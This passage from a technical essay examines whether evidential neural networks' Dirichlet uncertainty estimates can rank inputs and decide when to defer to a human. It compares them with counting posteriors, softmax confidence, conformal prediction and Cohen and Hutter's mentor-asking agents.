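The defence is weaker when a task involves ranking familiar inputs. Jürgens and colleagues list active learning among the tasks that need only relative uncertainty, but active learning must rank inputs partly by how much similar data the training set contains. A useful method should prioritise labelling a rare kind of bird over labelling more cats, even if the training set already contains a few photographs of the bird. But the loss pushes the total concentration towards the same value for both.

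The ranking can even be backwards. Suppose an engineer tosses 500 fair coins once each and another 500 a thousand times each, then trains a lookup table with a penalty weight of 0.1. A coin with one toss gets Dir(11, 1) or Dir(1, 11), with a mutual information of 0.035 nats. A coin with a thousand tosses gets approximately Dir(6, 6), with 0.040 nats. Mutual information would therefore rank every coin with one toss as less uncertain than every coin with a thousand, giving an AUROC of 0% for finding the coins that need more tosses. Vacuity would be the same for all 1,000 coins, so its AUROC would be 50%, while ranking the coins by how few tosses they had would give 100%.

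A real network may not do this badly, because it shares what it learns between images and the candidates for labelling are not in its training set. Evidential networks may still choose useful examples, since some unlabelled images are unfamiliar or have ambiguous predictions. But the theorem gives no reason to expect them to rank scarce data above plentiful data, and scores for detecting house numbers do not measure whether they do.

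### Comparison with ordinary confidence

Defending the ranking view also requires showing that the width ranks inputs better than the predicted probabilities do, since an ordinary classifier already provides those. High AUROC for mutual information doesn't establish this. Suppose a ten-class network had a total concentration of exactly 110 for every input, familiar or not. Its mutual information would be 0.035 nats for an image where it put almost all the probability on one class, and 0.040 where it spread the probability evenly over all ten. The difference is small, but AUROC depends only on the order. If the network's predictions were less decisive on unfamiliar images, mutual information could score far above chance even though the total concentration carried no information.

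Differential entropy depends even more on the average prediction. In the same example, it is −33.3 for the decisive prediction and −20.2 for the even one. Raising the decisive prediction's entropy to match would require cutting its total concentration from 110 to about 25.

This may explain the natural posterior network's results on CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where the same trained networks scored 17.8% with mutual information but 67.0% with differential entropy. Total concentration was probably higher for the SVHN house numbers than for the familiar CIFAR-10 photographs, while the average predictions for the house numbers were less decisive. The less decisive predictions would have partly offset the effect of the higher concentration on differential entropy.

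Some published detection results do not use the width. Pandey and colleagues fine-tuned networks on one or five images per class from CIFAR-100 and tested them against SVHN. With five images per class and a penalty weight of 1, their additional evidence term raised AUROC from 63.3% to 88.2%. The score was one minus the highest class probability, which any classifier can provide, though they describe the gain as better epistemic uncertainty. This large gain shows that evidential training can improve the predicted probabilities as a detector, but it is not evidence about whether S is useful.

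*GEM-FI* (2026), which introduces a new evidential model, comes closer to a direct test. It compares four scores, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100 and SVHN as the unfamiliar ones. Mutual information and total concentration separated familiar from unfamiliar data more clearly than the highest class probability or the entropy of the average prediction. This is evidence that the width can add useful information to the probabilities, at least within one model. A separately trained softmax classifier or an ensemble might still do better than all four scores.

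Hayta and colleagues made such a comparison on short spoken commands. Their simplified networks, including the softmax version, were about as accurate as classical evidential networks and about as good at withholding uncertain predictions. However, the task tested for mistakes on familiar commands, not for unfamiliar sounds. They cite mixed results from earlier work on changes in the data. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) found that softmax confidence fails on some tasks when the data shift, while Holm and colleagues (2023) found it competitive with Monte Carlo dropout for classifying text.

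An evidential network that beats softmax has not shown that its Dirichlet output is valuable, because other methods may beat softmax too. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) reports that its formulas, which use a Gaussian approximation, detected corrupted ImageNet images better than softmax at every level of corruption. Ensembles are a harder standard, but they also have limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* says they often improve calibration when the data shift moderately, but can still be confidently wrong when the content of the inputs changes severely.

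Shen and colleagues compare their method only with evidential and distilled networks, not with an ordinary softmax classifier or an ensemble before distillation, so their comparison doesn't settle the matter. A fairer test of the ranking defence would train an evidential network, a softmax classifier and an ensemble on the same images with the same architecture, then score each by its highest class probability, its energy and, where it has one, its mutual information.

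## Using the estimate to decide when to ask a human

In deferral, a system passes a decision to a human instead of acting on its own prediction. Ranking inputs by uncertainty is not enough for this, because the system has to determine whether an input is uncertain enough to justify interrupting a person. The simplest rule is to ask whenever epistemic uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold.

If the human's answers go back into the training set, this rule should lead to fewer requests over time without anyone adjusting the threshold. A new system requests help often because its uncertainty is high. As the answers add relevant labels, it should keep requesting help only with kinds of input that the answers have not covered. This requires the uncertainty to fall as relevant labels are added.

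### A threshold of 0.02 nats

Take an input whose two classes are equally likely, and a system that asks when mutual information exceeds 0.02 nats. Mutual information is what one further label would reveal about the class probabilities, so the system asks for as long as another label would be informative enough. For two equally likely classes it is very close to

1/(2S) − 1/(4S²)

which equals 0.02 when the total concentration S is about 24.5. The counting posterior has S = 2 + n after n labels, so it stops asking after about 23 labels. An ideal evidential network has S = 2 + 1/λ however many labels it has seen. The table gives the mutual information in nats when the labels split evenly.

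| Labels at the input | Counting posterior | Ideal network, λ = 0.1 | Ideal network, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.110 (asks) | 0.040 (asks) | 0.0049 (does not ask) |
| 10 | 0.040 (asks) | 0.040 (asks) | 0.0049 (does not ask) |
| 22 | 0.0204 (asks) | 0.040 (asks) | 0.0049 (does not ask) |
| 24 | 0.0189 (does not ask) | 0.040 (asks) | 0.0049 (does not ask) |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 (does not ask) | 0.040 (asks) | 0.0049 (does not ask) |

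At λ = 0.1, the estimate keeps triggering requests to a human, and even retraining on 10,000 human answers would not stop them. At λ = 0.01, it never triggers a request for a familiar input, even one with a single training label, where the network would output Dir(101, 1) with a mutual information of 0.004. The second failure is more dangerous, because users will notice constant requests but may assume that a network that makes none is competent.

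When the penalty weight λ falls below about 0.044, the system goes from referring every case to a human to referring none. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because a constant estimate is either always above it or always below it. Engineers also tend to choose λ for other reasons. Shen and colleagues found that small weights detect unfamiliar images best, but a small weight keeps the estimate below almost any threshold, so no cases are referred.

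Even with a well-behaved estimate, the threshold takes some care to set. The counting posterior's uncertainty falls below 0.02 nats after about 20 labels if they all agree, but only after about 213 if there are ten equally likely classes, so the threshold does not correspond to a fixed number of labels. If the estimated spread is too narrow, requests still stop because of the data, but too early. Bootstrap distillation with 80% subsets, for example, gives about half the correct spread for a coin, so its estimate would fall below the threshold after about eight labels instead of 23.

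Real networks do not reach the ideal output exactly, so some familiar images will cross any threshold near the typical value. Shen and colleagues found that average mutual information on test images hardly changed as the training set grew. A threshold rule would therefore probably have sent a similar share of images to a human at every training set size, but the study did not measure that share.

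### Thresholds set by percentile

If the network refers every input to a human, or none, an engineer may decide to rank the inputs and refer the most uncertain 5%. This always produces a reasonable number of requests, but the engineer's choice sets that number, regardless of how accurate the network is. If 10,000 inputs arrive each day, the system makes 500 requests. A network with 60% accuracy makes 4,000 errors a day, and 500 requests can catch at most an eighth of them. A network with 99% accuracy makes 100 errors, so at least 400 of its requests concern inputs it would have classified correctly.

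A fixed rate makes sense when the human's time is the limiting factor, as in a clinic where a radiologist can review 50 scans a day. It has the same drawback for every uncertainty measure, including the counting posterior, if the engineer recalculates the percentile after each round of training. If the engineer instead sets the threshold once and keeps it, the counting posterior's requests become rarer as labels come in, but an evidential network's may not. With two classes and λ = 0.01, the ideal mutual information for every familiar input lies between 0.0041 and 0.0049 nats. This band is so narrow that a small shift between training runs could move most inputs across the threshold.

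A percentile rule, such as taking the top 5%, would also select familiar inputs by their label noise. An ideal network gives every familiar input the same vacuity, so its mutual information varies only with the mix of labels. With two classes and λ = 0.1, it ranges from 0.035 nats when the label is certain to 0.040 when the labels split evenly. If only one label could be requested, the rule would choose a common input with 5,000 evenly split labels over a rare one with five labels that agree, although mutual information computed from label counts is 0.0001 nats for the common input and 0.060 for the rare one.

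### Three different reasons to ask

A system may need help because an input is unfamiliar, because the system has too little data on a familiar kind of input, or because its prediction is likely to be wrong. These reasons often occur together, but each requires a different measurement.

An unfamiliar input might be a photograph of a wheelchair sent to a network trained to recognize only cars, trucks and cats. A score that only ranks inputs is enough to flag the photograph for a person, who can say that none of the classes fits.

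The network has too little data on the rare bird, which appears in five training photographs. It may recognise the species and still have a poor estimate of how its markings vary. Finding such cases requires an uncertainty measure that falls with more photographs of the bird, but not with more photographs of cats. The threshold rule was meant to find these cases, but the fixed width is unsuitable for that purpose.

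A prediction can also be likely to fail even when there is plenty of data, as with the blurred digit that some annotators labeled 0 and others labeled 6. The average prediction already contains this information, and an ordinary classifier provides it.

The distinction affects how useful it is to ask a human. Dir(6, 6) and Dir(501, 501) both predict 50/50, so they give the same chance of error on the current input. If the only aim is to avoid that error and the average predictions are accurate, the width of the distribution doesn't matter. But a new label provides about 80 times as much information about the class probabilities under Dir(6, 6) as under Dir(501, 501) (0.040 nats against 0.0005). Epistemic uncertainty therefore matters most for deferral when the system will learn from the answer, or when there is reason to distrust its average prediction.

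### Catching likely errors

Shen and colleagues' closest experiment to deferral is on selective classification, in which a network answers some inputs and withholds its answer on others. They tested whether uncertainty separated misclassified CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 test images from correctly classified ones. They used total uncertainty because an error can come from lack of knowledge, ambiguous data or both. Their two scores were the entropy of the average prediction and the highest class probability.

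The table gives accuracy and AUROC in percent, with the highest class probability as the score.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network | 85.4 | 86.6 | 57.9 | 81.8 |
| Belief Matching | 88.7 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Posterior network | 88.4 | 89.2 | 58.0 | 82.6 |
| Natural posterior network | 83.2 | 86.4 | 56.0 | 82.2 |
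| 2018 method | 89.9 | 89.7 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| Fisher-information loss | 88.2 | 90.4 | 55.9 | 86.1 |
| EnD² | 89.4 | 89.6 | 65.0 | 85.3 |
| S2D | 89.1 | 89.3 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| Bootstrap distillation | 89.4 | 90.2 | 65.4 | 85.7 |

All nine methods find errors fairly well, but neither score depends on the total concentration once the average prediction is known. For example, the natural posterior network's mutual information was far worse than chance at detecting house numbers, yet its highest class probability ranked the network's errors with an AUROC of 86.4%. Good selective classification is therefore not evidence that a network's epistemic uncertainty is meaningful.

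The Fisher-information loss has the highest AUROC on both datasets, though it beats bootstrap distillation by only 0.2 points on CIFAR-10. These results don't support the clear advantage that Shen and colleagues describe for the distilled networks on this task. On CIFAR-100, changing the score makes as much difference as changing the method. Bootstrap distillation has an AUROC of 83.2% with entropy and 85.7% with the highest class probability.

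The distilled networks are more accurate, which AUROC does not reflect because it compares each network's errors only with that network's own correct answers. Suppose that uncertainty scores follow bell curves of equal width for correct and incorrect predictions, and that each CIFAR-100 network passes its most uncertain 30% of images to a human. The network with the Fisher-information loss would be wrong on about 27% of the images it kept, and the bootstrap-distilled network on about 18%, despite its slightly lower AUROC. The bootstrap-distilled network is clearly better for a user who has to accept the remaining errors, mainly because it makes fewer errors before any images are passed to a human.

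### Whether the human would do better

Whether to ask a human depends on the human's error rate as well as the network's, so even a perfect estimate of the network's error rate is not enough. Suppose the network has a 60% chance of being right about a blurred scan and a doctor has a 55% chance, while on a clearer scan the network has an 80% chance and the doctor 99%. Asking the doctor would make the result worse for the blurred scan and better for the clearer one, but a threshold on uncertainty would send the doctor the blurred scan first.

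Learning to defer, which Madras and colleagues proposed in 2018, deals with this by including the expert's performance in the training objective. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that such a system defers only the cases the expert is expected to handle better. The survey concludes that plausible threshold rules can be suboptimal even for a single decision. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) similarly argues that label uncertainty alone is a poor guide, because the decision should also reflect the consequences of errors and the expert's comparative advantage. Its method reweights each label based on the expert's loss, then defers when the reweighted labels are ambiguous.

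Another approach replaces the uncertainty score with a set of plausible labels. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses conformal prediction, which uses held-out labelled data to build sets that contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. If the set contains exactly one label, the system accepts the prediction. Otherwise, it uses records of the experts' past mistakes to choose which expert to ask. The guarantee requires the held-out data to resemble the data the system will be used on, but the threshold comes from measured errors rather than from λ.

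Conformal sets do not isolate lack of knowledge either. If a classifier correctly gives two classes equal probability, a set based on those probabilities will contain both or neither, however much data the classifier had. The system would therefore keep asking a human to predict a fair coin toss. More training data would reduce its requests only on inputs where the predictions become more decisive.

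In tasks with many steps, the system must also decide when to ask. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* treats this as a stopping problem. Waiting may reveal whether the system needs help, but the system may meanwhile take an action that no one can undo. It must also choose between asking the user and looking up facts. Looking up facts will not clarify an ambiguous request, and asking users for facts they may not know wastes their time. The system could use the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to make this choice, but in an evidential network both parts of the split depend on the penalty weight, so the choice would too.

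### Guarantees that requests die out

Work on cautious agents offers mathematical guarantees for the behaviour the threshold rule was supposed to have. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that can hand any decision to a mentor, who may be a human. The agent has a Bayesian posterior over models of the world and another over models of the mentor. It selects the most probable world models, adding them until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%, and follows the policy with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

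To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one mentor model at random from the posteriors and calculates the reward that mentor would earn in that world. It asks the mentor when this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random positive margin, or when its worst-case reward is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking approaches zero over time and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor.

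The proof depends on the posterior concentrating as data accumulates. Its central lemma is that the leading models' predictions all converge to the truth, because any model that doesn't predict correctly in the long run loses its posterior weight. If the posterior stayed equally wide forever, random draws from it could keep producing worlds in which the mentor does much better, and the agent would keep asking the mentor.

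*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a later design, an agent that imitates a demonstrator, in which the link between width and requests is easier to calculate. The agent takes each action with the lowest probability that any of its leading models assigns to the demonstrator taking it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. For example, suppose the demonstrator can go left or right, and one model gives left a probability of 50% while another gives it 90%. The lowest probabilities are 50% for left and 10% for right, so the agent asks the remaining 40% of the time.

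The agent drops a model when its posterior weight falls below a cut-off. If the two models start out equally likely and the cut-off is 0.1%, the agent drops the 90% model after 14 observed choices that split evenly. The remaining model's probabilities add up to one, so the agent stops asking the human.

One can adapt this rule to a Dirichlet distribution by treating the central 95% of the distribution as the leading models. If the demonstrator tosses a fair coin, the probability of asking is then the width of the 95% interval.

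| Choices observed | Counting posterior | Ideal network, λ = 0.1 | Ideal network, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 53% | 19% |
| 100 | 19% | 53% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 53% | 19% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 53% | 19% |

If the agent sees the demonstrator's choice only when it asks, it would make about 20,000 requests in the first million decisions with the counting posterior. With the evidential network, it would make about 530,000 at λ = 0.1 and 190,000 at λ = 0.01. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) sets a formal standard under which the number of requests must grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Counting meets this standard because requests grow roughly as the two-thirds power of the number of decisions, whereas a fixed width fails it because requests grow in direct proportion to decisions.

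Asking rarely is not enough, because a network with no penalty, whose ideal output is a point mass, would never ask and would meet the standard from the start. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* therefore also requires the agent to avoid catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor in the long run. Cohen and colleagues point out the opposite loophole, that an imitator that always asked would easily satisfy their safety results, so they had to prove both that the agent stays close to the demonstrator and that its requests die out. An evidential network can satisfy either condition with the right λ, but under this rule no positive λ makes it ask often at first and rarely later.

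They also ran a small simulation in which an assistant learned to recommend restaurants to three demanding clients by imitating a human. It had about half a million candidate models of that human. Over 32,768 time steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the assistant asked the human about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The true model was among the candidates, which gave the assistant a considerable advantage.

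The requests should continue in some situations, as Cohen and Hutter's agent shows. One of its world models might match the true one except that all reward ends if some unprecedented disaster occurs. Until the disaster happens, the two models make identical predictions about everything the agent sees, so ordinary experience never changes their relative weight. An agent that considers a large enough share of its posterior therefore remains cautious about the disaster while it stops asking about routine matters.

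These guarantees hold for idealised agents. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world model is among those the agent considers, give no limit on how long the requests take to die out, and acknowledge that the agent is practical to compute only for very simple sets of models. Their argument requires uncertainty that shrinks with data, but this property alone would not be enough to extend their safety results to a neural network.

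### Checks before relying on the estimate

An engineer can test whether a network's uncertainty is suitable for deferral without first settling the theoretical questions. The most direct test is to retrain the network on growing subsets of the data, as Shen and colleagues did, and record how often it would defer to a human on the same held-out inputs at a fixed threshold. The number of weight updates should stay the same, so that the effect of longer training isn't mistaken for the effect of more data. A small decline in deferrals is weak evidence that the uncertainty is suitable, because mutual information falls slightly when a network merely learns to separate inputs it used to confuse.

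A second test is to vary the penalty weight λ and measure again what share of inputs is sent to a human. Some dependence on λ is acceptable with little data, just as a Bayesian's prior matters at first, but it should fade as the training set grows. If changing λ can still move that share from all inputs to none when the training set is large, the uncertainty estimate reflects the choice of λ rather than a lack of data.

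Averages over a whole test set can hide what happens to rare inputs, so the engineer should also hold out a specific group. One could train the network with 0, 5, 50 and 500 photographs of one bird species, keeping the rest of the data the same, and measure its uncertainty on new photographs of that species. The step from 0 to 5 mostly tests whether the network detects unfamiliar inputs, while the steps from 5 to 500 test whether its uncertainty responds to the amount of data. An evidential network could pass the first test and fail the second. Adding thousands of photographs of cats and dogs should leave the uncertainty about the bird roughly unchanged.

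Finally, the width is worth using only if it works better than plain confidence. To compare them, the engineer can train an ordinary classifier with the same architecture, allow both systems the same number of requests, and count the errors that remain, including the human's. If the human's answers will become training data, the comparison should also cover accuracy after retraining, because labels selected using a score that catches few current errors might still prevent the most errors later.
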